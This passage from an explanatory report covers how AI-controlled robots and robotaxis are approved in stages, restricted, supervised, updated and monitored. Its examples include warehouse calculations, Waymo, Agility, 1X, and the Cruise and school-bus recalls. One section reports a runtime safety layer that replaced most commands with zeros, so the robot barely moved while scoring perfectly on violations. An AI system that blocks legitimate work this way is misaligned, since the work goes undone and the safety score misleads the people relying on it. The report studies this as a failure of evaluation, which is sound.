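| Exposure | The robots work at night behind locked gates | Few trials with people nearby | Opening a gate stops the robots | A cleaner is still inside when the gates lock |
| Recovery | An attendant stays in the aisles | Nobody has shown that the robots can get out of trouble alone | The robots start only after the attendant signs in | The attendant is busy with another robot |

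Narrowing the tasks works best when testers already know where the controller fails. If it drops heavy totes, a 10-kilogram limit avoids those failures. The limit doesn't address a weakness that also appears in the permitted tasks, such as a tendency to overlook crouching people.

Lower speed helps even when nobody knows what will go wrong. An arm moving half as fast hits with half the force, by the approximate formula for a brief collision, and needs only a quarter of the distance to brake. But a slower robot may spend twice as long beside each person, which allows more time for a collision. Lower speed also doesn't reduce the weight of a tote that falls, so the owner may need to limit payload too.

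Keeping people away makes up for more missing evidence than any other restriction, because the policy is very unlikely to hurt someone who isn't near the robot. But the owner learns nothing about how the policy behaves near people. A fleet working only at night could complete two million transfers in a year without anyone nearby during any of them. If someone does get in, it may well be a technician bending over a jammed robot, and the trials may have included very few people in that position.

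An attendant can rarely prevent the first impact but can free someone the arm has pinned or move a robot that is blocking a fire exit.

A motor too weak to exceed a speed limit enforces it more reliably than ordinary software, where somebody can change the setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that software check the current conditions before each task and then allow it, restrict it, deny it or pass the decision to a person. The warehouse robot might carry an 8-kilogram tote normally through an empty aisle, slow down near a person, refuse all work after a scanner fault, and ask a supervisor about a tote with no label. The software has to keep checking during the task because a person can walk into an empty aisle at any time.

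The software can enforce only limits that someone has written precisely. According to the same survey, "indoor operation" is too broad because it does not specify the loads, the tools, how close people may come, or what supervision the robot needs.

### Waymo's four means of limiting a deployment

Favarò and colleagues describe four means by which Waymo's Safety Board can control the remaining risk when it approves a release.

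| Means | At Waymo | A warehouse equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| ODD scope | Leave out newer capabilities, such as driving in denser fog, until there is enough confidence in them | Leave out totes above 10 kg |
| Phased release | Put the release on part of the fleet at a time in each area, with a plan written beforehand and extra monitoring | Start with two robots |
| Cap on total mileage | Set the maximum distance the fleet may drive | Set a maximum number of exposed transfers |
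| Distribution among locations | Decide how many of those miles each city gets | Allow fewer transfers at the busy crossing by the packing tables |

The distribution of conditions within an ODD matters because places covered by the same ODD can have different risks. In an example from Favarò and colleagues, a release is approved for rain up to a certain intensity in two cities. If one city gets heavy rain more often, using the same software there involves more uncertainty.

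A phased release protects people only if problems appear before the next phase. Suppose the warehouse controller makes a harmful contact in 1 of every 4,000 exposed transfers. Two robots together make 16 exposed transfers a shift, so the first harmful contact would take 250 shifts on average. An owner who expands to 20 robots after two weeks without a harmful contact has learned almost nothing about this risk. Extra monitoring should therefore track more common warning signs, such as how often the scanner stops the arm.

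The owner can calculate a cap on exposed transfers from the test results. Suppose the owner will accept no more than one harmful contact per phase, even if the true rate is at its upper bound. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, so the first phase may include 1,000 exposed transfers. If that phase is harmless, the 4,000 clean results support about 1,333 more. After 13 harmless phases, the owner would have enough evidence for a full year of 40,000 exposed transfers.

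In practice it would take longer, because checking the results after every phase requires the stricter bounds used in sequential tests. This plan also gathers its evidence with real people in front of the arm. It would be better to run most of those transfers with a dummy and keep the cap to protect against whatever the dummy trials missed.

### A staged release for prototypes

Waymo can compare a new release with earlier ones, but UNICARagil's four self-driving prototypes had no such history. The project's partners built them from new components rather than on a base vehicle that had already been through a full safety process. Loba and colleagues describe how the project released the prototypes in five stages.

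| Stage | What the release committee permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person drives the vehicle on a test site at up to about 5 km/h |
| 2 | A person drives it on a test site without that speed limit |
| 3 | Automated functions run in a controlled environment, with a safety driver ready to take over |
| 4 | The team rehearses the demonstration without guests |
| 5 | The public attends the demonstration on a test track |

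Early in development, the project team agreed which documents each stage would require. Developers also had to release their own components. If the camera software wasn't ready for stage 3, everyone could see from its missing release that it was delaying the vehicle.

In the last stage, marshals beside the track could still stop a vehicle by radio. The organisers kept outsiders off the vehicles' paths and chose routes to suit each prototype's abilities. The vehicles had an experimental "safe halt" function, but the safety engineers did not count it as reducing risk and treated it as another possible cause of dangerous behaviour.

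Loba and colleagues found it difficult to decide how much evidence to require at each stage. If a project asks for too much, developers wait for paperwork before they can test new functions, but if it asks for too little, the committee can't tell whether the protective measures work. They found it helpful to identify the components needed for the next stage from the vehicle's architecture. In the warehouse, an engineer who drives a robot by remote control through an empty hall needs evidence about its brakes and emergency stop, but not yet about the policy.

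The process ended with one demonstration on a closed track. Loba and colleagues had no comparison project, so their experience shows that a team can carry out the process and that it improved communication, but not how many accidents it prevented.

### A pilot with two robots

Suppose the warehouse owner starts with 2 of the 20 robots for 20 shifts. At 400 transfers per robot per shift, the two robots make 2 × 20 × 400 = 16,000 transfers. A person is within reach in 2% of them, which gives 320 exposed transfers.

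| Restrictions in the pilot | Upper bound per exposed transfer | Harmful contacts at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller fleet and shorter period | 0.25% | 0.8 |
| The robots also stop on faults and avoid near-limit loads and dim aisles | 0.1% | 0.32 |
| A separate stop also misses at most 1 demand in 100 | 0.001% | 0.0032 |

A robot that stops on faults and avoids near-limit conditions does only nominal work. The bound for nominal work is then 0.1% instead of the 0.136% in the residual-risk statement, because the testers no longer have to divide the permitted 5% error among three sets of trials.

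This calculation assumes that the robots detect every fault. If they missed one fault in ten, they would make about 1.3 exposed transfers with an undetected fault during the pilot. At the 2% bound for degraded conditions, that would add only 0.026 harmful contacts.

The separate stop has to be new because the original scanner and protective stop were working during the 3,000 trials, so the 0.1% bound already includes their effect. Counting them again would make the robots look a hundred times safer than the evidence supports. The new stop might be a pressure-sensitive cover that halts the arm on light contact. About 300 tests without a miss would support an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. If this bound and the one for nominal work each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

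The figure of 0.0032 also holds only if the two protections fail independently. The cover can't detect a contact if the corner of a tote hits the person first. If a tenth of the remaining harmful contacts happen that way, the pilot's total at the bound is 0.32 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.035, which is about eleven times 0.0032.

The pilot limits harm very effectively but provides little additional evidence that the controller is safe. If the robots complete all 320 exposed transfers without a harmful contact, the owner can at best add them to the 3,000 clean trials, which lowers the 95% bound from 0.100% to 0.090%. Halving the original bound would take more than nine such pilots. Without the extra restrictions, a controller at the 0.25% bound has a 45% chance of completing the pilot without a harmful contact. The same controller would strike about 100 people a year in the full fleet.

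The pressure-sensitive cover makes a pilot with no recorded harm even harder to interpret, because it could have stopped the arm during, say, five dangerous movements. The owner should count every activation of the cover as evidence about the controller. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

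The pilot can measure how often each condition occurs in this building, which dummy trials can't. If faults affect 4% of the 16,000 transfers and occur independently, the owner will know the fault rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The measured rate would replace one of the guesses in the residual-risk statement.

### Humanoids behind barriers

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that every Digit humanoid the company has deployed in the field works behind physical barriers that separate it from employees when its movement or balance presents a risk.

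Agility tried other protections first. Its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot could fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot, which brings it to a controlled stop before cutting the power, and gave staff at the site a handheld control. The company still concluded that these measures could not guarantee the safety of people nearby. That conclusion is useful evidence because Agility has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

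BMW says it also added safety barriers and partitions when it tried Figure AI's humanoid at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours during a ten-month pilot in 2025. The pilot provides evidence that the robot can do the work, but not about how it behaves near people if the barriers kept everyone out of its reach.

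Without a fence, Agility's planned Digit 5 would rely on cameras and AI software, running on an NVIDIA safety computer, to detect people. techAU reports that Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, with early access for customers in the first half of 2027. If the trained model that detects people performs a safety function, European approval will probably involve a notified body. According to TecnoAndroid, 89 member countries have yet to vote on the ISO standard for balancing robots.

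A robot designed to work beside people does not yet have clearance to do so. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether anyone has cleared a humanoid to work beside people without barriers.

### A humanoid at home

The home robot NEO, made by 1X, relies on its physical design and limits on its tasks because a family can't fence off a robot that does their housework. 1X's *NEO* lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), a soft body and joints with no places to pinch a finger. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported in November 2026 that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks alone, and that 1X will block cooking entirely at first.

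Low weight is a strong restriction on severity because it limits the harm a robot can do even when its software fails. Fortune (2026) reported that NEO sometimes falls over. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, a falling NEO releases about 250 joules and a falling Digit 5 about 1,150. But NEO still weighs 30 kilograms, enough to badly hurt a small child if it falls on one.

Speed is more worrying. 1X lists NEO's walking speed as 1.4 metres a second, its maximum running speed as 6.2 and its hand speed as 8. At full running speed, the robot has nearly 20 times as much kinetic energy as at a walk. 1X also lists a head injury score below 250 but does not give the impact speed for that score. A buyer should ask what prevents the robot from reaching its top speeds indoors, and whether that limit depends on the same software as the learned controller.

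Owners can also mark rooms that NEO may not enter. The Robot Report describes these "no-go" zones as a privacy feature. Parents might use one to keep the robot out of a nursery, but a feature designed for privacy may not be as reliable as a safety function.

For chores that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely through a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania reports that the owner has to admit the operator each time and that lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. The operator makes up for skills NEO lacks but is not a safety monitor, because NEO works autonomously by default and nobody at 1X watches it while it does.

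Remote operation also makes demonstrations harder to interpret. Fortune reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test by a Wall Street Journal reporter. The test provided evidence about the robot's body and its operator, but not about its learned controller.

### Safety monitors in robotaxis

A safety monitor in a robotaxi is an employee who rides in the car, watches the software and can intervene. Companies use monitors when they don't yet have enough evidence to let the car handle every failure by itself. Waymo's driverless service no longer uses them.

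It would be useful to know what evidence convinced Waymo to remove its safety drivers, but when Loba and colleagues looked in 2024 for published requirements for doing so, they found that Waymo had not disclosed any. It is unconfirmed which robotaxi services still carried monitors in December 2026, or what regulators required before a company could remove them.

### What a supervisor can prevent

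People are too slow to prevent many collisions. If the warehouse arm is 30 centimetres from someone and moving towards them at half a metre a second, it reaches them in 0.6 seconds. An attendant who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the movement and press a button is too late, and a remote operator also has to wait for the video. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection and gives people decisions that allow more time, such as whether to authorise an unusual task or how to recover from a failure.

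Attention is harder to maintain when failures are rare. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was not watching the road. In this warehouse, a controller that makes a harmful contact in 1 of every 4,000 exposed transfers does so once every 4,000 robot-hours. For an attendant watching ten robots, that is an average of one event every 50 shifts, and the attendant would have to be looking at the right robot to see it. Improving the controller makes it even harder to stay attentive, because the events are further apart.

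Supervisors also need information at the right level of detail. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that supervisors can't catch an error in a detail if they approve only a general plan, but may miss the one action that matters among hundreds if they have to review them all. For example, a warehouse manager who approves the day's transfers can't know that the arm will swing too wide on one of them.

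The number of robots per person depends on how often they need help. If faults affect 4% of the 400 transfers in a shift and the robots stop each time, each robot needs help 16 times a shift. At two minutes per restart, this is the attendant's workload:

| Robots | Stops per shift | Time spent on restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| 10 | 160 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 15 | 240 | 8 hours |
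| 20 | 320 | 10 hours 40 minutes |

One attendant can easily look after the two-robot pilot but could not cope with the full fleet. Delays become serious well before the attendant runs out of hours. When a robot stops, the attendant is already busy about 6% of the time in a fleet of two and more than half the time in a fleet of ten. Waiting is harmless if the robot has parked safely, but not if it has pinned someone or is holding a tote over an aisle.

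Market Business News reports that Figure AI's robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. If a robot with that success rate attempted ten chores a day in each home, and a remote operator took 15 minutes to fix each failure, one operator could serve about seven homes in an eight-hour shift.

These calculations can't replace measurements of real supervisors. Zhu and Cai say an evaluation should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their workload is, and whether the system recovers. They also say existing examples don't establish when people should intervene, especially if they supervise many systems at once.

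The warehouse testers could, without warning the attendants, stage dangerous arm movements towards a dummy during ordinary shifts. If the attendants stopped the arm in time in 12 of 20 tests, the results would support a success rate of at least 39% at 95% confidence. An approver could then credit the attendants with preventing about four in ten of these events, rather than all.

The testers should examine the handover too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the person taking over what the robot is doing, what hazard it has detected, which actions are available and how much time remains. The system should also record who is in control. Otherwise an attendant and the remote operator may each assume that the other is handling a stopped robot.

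### What should lift a restriction

The approver should write down what evidence would lift a restriction when imposing it. These conditions would suit the warehouse.

| Restriction | Evidence that should lift it |
|---|---|
| Totes of at most 10 kg | Random trials with totes up to 15 kg and a worn gripper, with a drop rate below the agreed limit |
| Half speed | Contact forces and stopping distances measured at full speed with full totes |
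| Night work only | Trials with standing, crouching and reaching dummies in the daytime layout, with an acceptable bound for each posture |
| A stop after every fault | Trials of each fault in which the robot continues or parks without a harmful contact |
| An attendant in the aisles | Trials in which the robot recovers or waits safely without help, and a record of why attendants intervened |

Most of this evidence has to come from outside the restricted operation. A month of carrying 10-kilogram totes provides almost no evidence about carrying 15-kilogram ones. The attendant's record is an exception, because it comes from the pilot. If the attendant intervened 40 times and engineers can show from the logs that the robot would have stopped safely in 38 of those cases, they should study the other two before removing the attendant.

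Zhu and Cai propose an order for testing AI systems that control physical equipment. Developers first test the components on recorded or simulated data. They then use real hardware with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, experts supervise limited tasks, with stopping conditions fixed in advance and enough repetitions to reveal ordinary failures. After that, developers introduce faults and test recovery. Only then should they allow longer unattended operation, more kinds of equipment or more freedom. Zhu and Cai argue that as the limits relax, the evidence required should increase faster than the range of actions the system is allowed to take.

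Lifting restrictions one at a time is usually safer. If the owner moves the robots to daytime work and doubles their speed in the same week, nobody will know which change caused a rise in scanner stops. The approver also has to check whether the case for lifting one restriction depends on another staying in place. For example, evidence that the robots can work safely around staff at half speed does not support daytime work at full speed.

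### Limits that last and limits that disappear

Temporary restrictions often last longer than planned. Agility said in March 2026 that it was on track to deliver the first humanoid able to share space with people safely that year. It unveiled Digit 5 in September, but even early access does not start until 2027. Taking longer may well be the right decision, but the barriers separating the robots from people remain in place in the meantime.

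A restriction can also become permanent because nobody pays for the tests that would lift it. The warehouse owner might rearrange shifts around night work, find that the robots earn enough, and never run the daytime trials. That is fine if the restriction still works after several years. A locked gate with regular inspections probably will, but a strip of tape on the floor or an arrangement that depends on one unusually careful attendant won't.

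Owners are more likely to remove a restriction too early if it is expensive. At the pilot's ratio of one attendant for every two robots, the full fleet of 20 would need ten attendants. If a person can move 100 totes an hour, ten people could do the work of all 20 robots, so the attendants would cancel the labour savings. The owner would be under strong pressure to remove them, whether or not the evidence supported doing so.

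Manufacturers face similar pressure. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility had $300 million in orders when it introduced the robot, months before early access. Each month of further testing delays revenue, though this doesn't necessarily mean that Agility will compromise on safety. The company argues that safety is good for business because each advance opens a larger market, from factories to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. That gives a company a reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to enter the next market before its competitors.

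The approving board can make a restriction harder to drop without evidence by giving it a review date, after which the robots stop unless the board renews the restriction or lifts it in writing. Only the board that imposed a restriction should be able to remove it, so that a site manager who is short of staff can't decide alone that an attendant is no longer necessary.

Moving from the pilot to full service should require a new residual-risk statement. If the pilot has been harmless and the owner counts all 320 exposed transfers as clean nominal trials, the ceiling for the unrestricted fleet falls from about 102 harmful contacts a year to about 97.

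## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal of approval

After the robots in the invented warehouse start work, engineers retrain the controller, somebody bumps a camera, and the owner moves a shelf. Each change undermines part of the evidence behind the approval. An approver might sort these changes as follows.

| Change | Evidence to gather again | Evidence that usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Normal, fault and near-boundary trials, and comparisons with the simulator | The scanner's rating |
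| Different gripper | Contact pressure, drop rate, stopping distance and trials with the new tool | The scanner's rating |
| Moved camera | Trials with the new view, and tests of anything else that uses the camera | Brakes and force limits |
| Worn brake or joint | Stopping distance, accuracy and maximum load | The scanner's rating |
| New computer or software | Delays, reaction times and trials at the new speed | Mechanical limits |
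| New aisle layout | Exposure, separation distances and the scanner's blind spots | The arm's contact forces |

Nobody asks for a new approval when a brake wears out, which is why the approval also needs an expiry date.

### How retraining spreads

In a conventional program, an engineer can often correct the rule for heavy totes without touching the rule for people. A trained network has no separate rules, and the same weights contribute to nearly every command. If f(x, θ) is the command for observation x with weights θ, a small change Δθ alters the command by about

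Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x, θ) · Δθ

where ∇f measures how sensitive the command is to each weight. Retraining chooses Δθ to improve the commands on the training examples. Commands for all other observations change too, and nobody has checked those.

Suppose a simple controller sets the arm's speed to *w* times its distance from the nearest obstacle. Engineers find the arm too slow in open space and raise *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 per second. Two metres from an obstacle, the speed rises from 1.0 to 1.2 metres a second, as they wanted, but it also rises by 20% when the arm is half a metre from a person.

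A small change in movement can have a large effect. If the old version of a controller kept the robot one centimetre from a person's elbow, a new version that moves it two centimetres closer will cause a collision.

Qin, Luan and colleagues point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) that a retrained skill has no changelog and that engineers can't compare two versions line by line. Engineers have to compare how the versions behave instead.

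### Regression tests and rollback

A regression is a task or situation that the new version handles worse than the old one. Testers look for regressions by running both versions in matched pairs of trials and counting how many failures become successes and how many successes become failures. If an update fixes 30 failures in 1,000 pairs and introduces 10, the success rate rises by two percentage points, even though the ten new failures might all involve crouching people.

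The testers should replay every past near miss with each new version. They still need fresh trials, because the developer may have trained the update on those near misses.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor allows performance to decline gradually. Suppose the gate tolerates a 10% drop in score, and five updates in a row each score 9% lower than the version before. All five pass, but the fifth scores only 62% as high as the version the board originally approved. The gate should therefore also compare each update with that original version and keep its absolute limits on harm.

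If an update causes problems, the owner can roll back to the previous weights, but this works only if the rest of the configuration is unchanged. If a technician has fitted a new gripper in the meantime, the old weights and the new gripper form a combination that nobody has approved. The owner should also rehearse the rollback before an emergency, to check that the old version still loads.

### The cost of a badly set gate

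Qin and colleagues measured what a gate and a rollback mechanism catch, using a simulated two-armed robot that learns to put a peg in a hole. They ran the experiment four times, starting the training from a different random seed each time. In each run, they replaced three of the 13 updates with versions damaged by adding noise to the weights. The gate ran the new version and the current one 30 times each, and accepted the new one if its average score was no more than 10% lower.

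The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions, but these were easy to catch because the damage cut their scores by 16% to 36%, well beyond the gate's tolerance. The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the undamaged updates, with rates of 0% for two seeds and 40% and 50% for the other two. Some of these rejected updates may have been real regressions, which ordinary training can also cause, but the researchers did not check.

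In a separate set of runs, they accepted every update and rolled it back if the score fell more than 15% below its recent median. This caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions. All three misses came from one seed, where the drops stayed within the tolerance. A rollback happens only after the robot has used the bad version, which may be too late if people are nearby.

Rejecting a good update can also hurt people. Suppose an update would halve the 13 harmful contacts a year expected in the hypothetical warehouse. Each month of delay would result in about half an additional harmful contact on average. If the developer submits one such update a month and the gate rejects half of them by chance, the average delay is a month. Running more trials reduces these mistaken rejections without letting more regressions through, as loosening the threshold would.

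In a much worse example from the same study, a runtime governance layer, which checks each command before the robot carries it out, cut safety violations by 98% to 100% on five single-arm tasks, mainly by stopping the robot. A forbidden zone had been placed in the middle of the workspace, and the software added an 8-centimetre margin around it. Across all six tasks, the layer replaced 75% to 100% of the commands with zeros.

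The robot completed no tasks with the layer switched on, but this is weak evidence that it barely moved, because even without the layer it failed every trial on five tasks and succeeded in only one of 50 trials on the sixth. The discarded commands are stronger evidence of this.

The original evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks, so a motionless robot would have received a perfect score. The evaluation code also gave the layer the same position at every step, wherever the arm was. Qin and colleagues suggest checking that the layer permits a movement known to be good and that it receives the robot's actual position. These two checks would have exposed the errors, and both would take the warehouse testers an afternoon.

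### Approving updates in advance

Makers of medical software also want to retrain their models after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows them to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

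A similar plan for the invented warehouse might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining the same model on new images of totes, with the same sensors, speed limits and ODD |
| Tests | 3,000 exposed transfers without a harmful contact, the full set of fault trials and all past near misses |
| Impact assessment | Which hazards could get worse, and how staff would notice and restore the old version |
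| Changes that need a new approval | A new gripper, heavier totes or a retrained model for detecting people |

The plan sets out an approved procedure for updates, and an update that fails the tests is not deployed in the warehouse. The description of permitted changes needs to be much more specific than "performance improvements".

The approach doesn't transfer perfectly to robots. A developer of software that reads X-rays can run each new version on thousands of stored images overnight. A robot's movements change what its cameras see, so stored images can't show what would have happened if a new version had moved differently. The 3,000 trials would take one robot 60 hours, which is practical for monthly updates but not for daily ones. The FDA also reviews the plan independently, while a robot company might write and approve its own.

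### Substantial modification in European law

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The modification can be physical or digital. It is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes it after the machine is on the market or in use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
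- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

If the warehouse owner retrains the controller to work faster, and the robots then need a second scanner wired into the protective stop, the owner would probably become the manufacturer and have to complete a new risk assessment and declaration. If the robot's manufacturer had planned the update, it would not be a substantial modification, and the manufacturer would remain responsible. This resembles the FDA's approach, except that no authority has to approve the list of planned changes when the manufacturer is allowed to assess its own machine.

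The last condition leaves a gap because an update might send the arm towards people ten times as often, yet the owner could argue that the machine needs no new protection because the existing scanner is sufficient. A release gate should therefore cover more changes than the law does, and require a new review of the relevant evidence whenever the weights change.

### What to monitor

Harmful contacts are too rare to give early warning. If the hypothetical fleet causes 13 a year and an update increases the rate by half, the owner would expect about 20 in the following year, but chance could also produce that many at the old rate.

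Protective stops show a change much sooner. Suppose the scanners stop the robots eight times a shift across the fleet. Over five shifts, the owner would expect 40 stops, give or take about six. If the rate rose by half, the total would be about 60, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the owner would notice within a week.

Each measure can rise for several reasons.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | Another possible cause |
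|---|---|---|
| Near misses | The arm passes closer to people | People stand closer once they are used to the robots |
| Interventions | The robots get stuck more often | A new attendant is more cautious |
| Protective stops | The arm heads for people more often | The aisles are busier |
| Near-boundary transfers | The work has changed | The light sensor needs recalibrating |

Reporting near misses and stops per exposed transfer helps show whether an increase comes from a worse controller or a busier aisle. A drop in either rate also needs explaining, because a scanner that suddenly no longer triggers may have tape over it.

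Monitoring can also test the assumptions behind the residual-risk statement. One is that 1% of exposed transfers are near-boundary, or about 32 of the 3,200 that the fleet makes in 20 shifts. If the logs contain 160, the true share is about 5% and the statement's ceiling of 100 harmful contacts a year is too low.

### Runtime failure detectors

A runtime failure detector tries to predict, while the robot is working, that it will fail its task. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built one from the intermediate numbers that the VLA model π0.5 computes anyway. They trained a simple linear formula on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains. The detector then calculates

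score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t ÷ T)

where t is the time since the task began and T is the average duration of a successful run. If a transfer normally takes 72 seconds and the formula estimates after 54 seconds that 60% remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. A score above a set threshold triggers the alarm.

The researchers compared this detector with others on 600 simulated trials, half of which were failures. The others included SAFE, which also learns from failed runs, and Robometer, a separate model that watches the robot on video. These are the results when each detector raised a false alarm in 5% of successful trials.

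| Detector | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, trained further | 34% | 72% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber real ones in the hypothetical fleet, which makes 8,000 transfers a shift. If 99.9% of transfers succeed, there would be eight failures and about 400 false alarms. A detector that catches 64% of failures would find about five of them, so only about 1 alarm in 80 would be real. Checking the false alarms at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours of staff time per shift.

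The progress probe performed unevenly on a physical arm. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored it by how reliably it rated failed moments as riskier than successful ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report an average of 0.78, although the scores for the six tasks average 0.72. The probe scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans. The individual scores are imprecise because each task had 20 trials.

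The false-alarm rate can also change after deployment. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) explain that an alarm threshold is reliable only if the runs used to set it resemble the robot's actual work. They added runs with changes such as extra objects and reworded instructions. They measured the detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For the policy π0 on a physical arm, the added runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 on the same test.

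Detectors for specific faults may be more useful for now. *ActFovea* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the camera images change as expected from the robot's movements. The monitor triggered a safe response in every trial with frozen images, the fault that caused so much unintended contact in the earlier camera tests.

None of these detectors should replace a protective stop. A progress probe can miss an arm striking someone if the arm is still moving the tote on schedule. Kim and colleagues also describe interventions triggered by a model's uncertainty as still immature.

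### When field data should end an approval

Field data can overturn a residual-risk statement much faster than they can confirm it. Suppose the warehouse owner approves a controller, relying on a statement that harmful contacts will average no more than one a year. If the statement is true, the chance of at least one harmful contact in the first month is no more than 8%, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 300. One contact in that month is reason for serious doubt, and after two the owner should no longer rely on the statement.

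Confirming the claimed rate of harmful contact at 95% confidence takes 120,000 exposed transfers without a harmful contact, or three years of operation. With monthly updates, the owner would use 36 versions of the controller in that time, and no version would have more than a month of field data. Each update makes the existing record less relevant, which is an easily overlooked drawback of updating often.

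The board should decide in advance which events suspend the approval.

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful contact | Stop all 20 robots | Engineers find the cause and test the remedy |
| Failed or late protective stop | Stop every robot with that type of stop | The stop passes its original tests again |
| Unapproved change | Stop the affected robots | Staff reverse the change or the board approves it |
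| Too many near misses or protective stops | Go back to the previous restrictions | The board reviews the logs |
| Missing monitoring data | Keep people out of the aisles | The data are complete again |

One harmful contact should stop the whole fleet because all the robots share the same weights. Anyone in the building should be able to stop the robots, but only the board should be able to restart them after a suspension.

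### Cruise in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the DMV said that the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but that internet problems probably interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

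Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. It estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed such a rare hazard, but a trial with a dummy under the car might have. Pulling over after the crash was supposed to make the situation safer, so a release gate has to test how a robot behaves after a collision as well as whether it avoids one.

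The DMV could withdraw Cruise's approval and did, but at first it depended on Cruise to explain what had happened. In the warehouse, the full recording of any contact should go straight to the board, so that the project team can't choose where the video ends.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo had a careful release gate, so its school-bus recall is a better test of one. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring identified the event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason.

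The recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025, so the fault apparently came from an update that had passed Waymo's release gate. According to the filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on, breaking a law that protects children.

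NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was still in the road. Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but in a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the district counted five violations after that date. Waymo completed another update on 17 November and filed the recall in December.

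KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five violations after the first assurance were a good reason to restrict the cars until the new fix had its own safety record. Replacing them with human drivers for eight hours a day might have caused more harm, since Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and no injuries from the school-bus fault, but that average is weak evidence of how the cars behave near school buses.

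The violations continued. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported that a mistake by remote assistance staff had allowed the car to pass. The headline overstates this, because the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. But if the account is right, a software update alone could not have fixed the problem, and the release gate has to cover the remote staff as well as the model.

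Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported on 9 November 2026 that the regulator was examining whether the recall had worked, since most of the violations came after the remedy. The period after the remedy was about four times as long as the one before, and people were watching more closely, so the higher count doesn't prove that the update failed or made the cars worse. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a more useful measure. About 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

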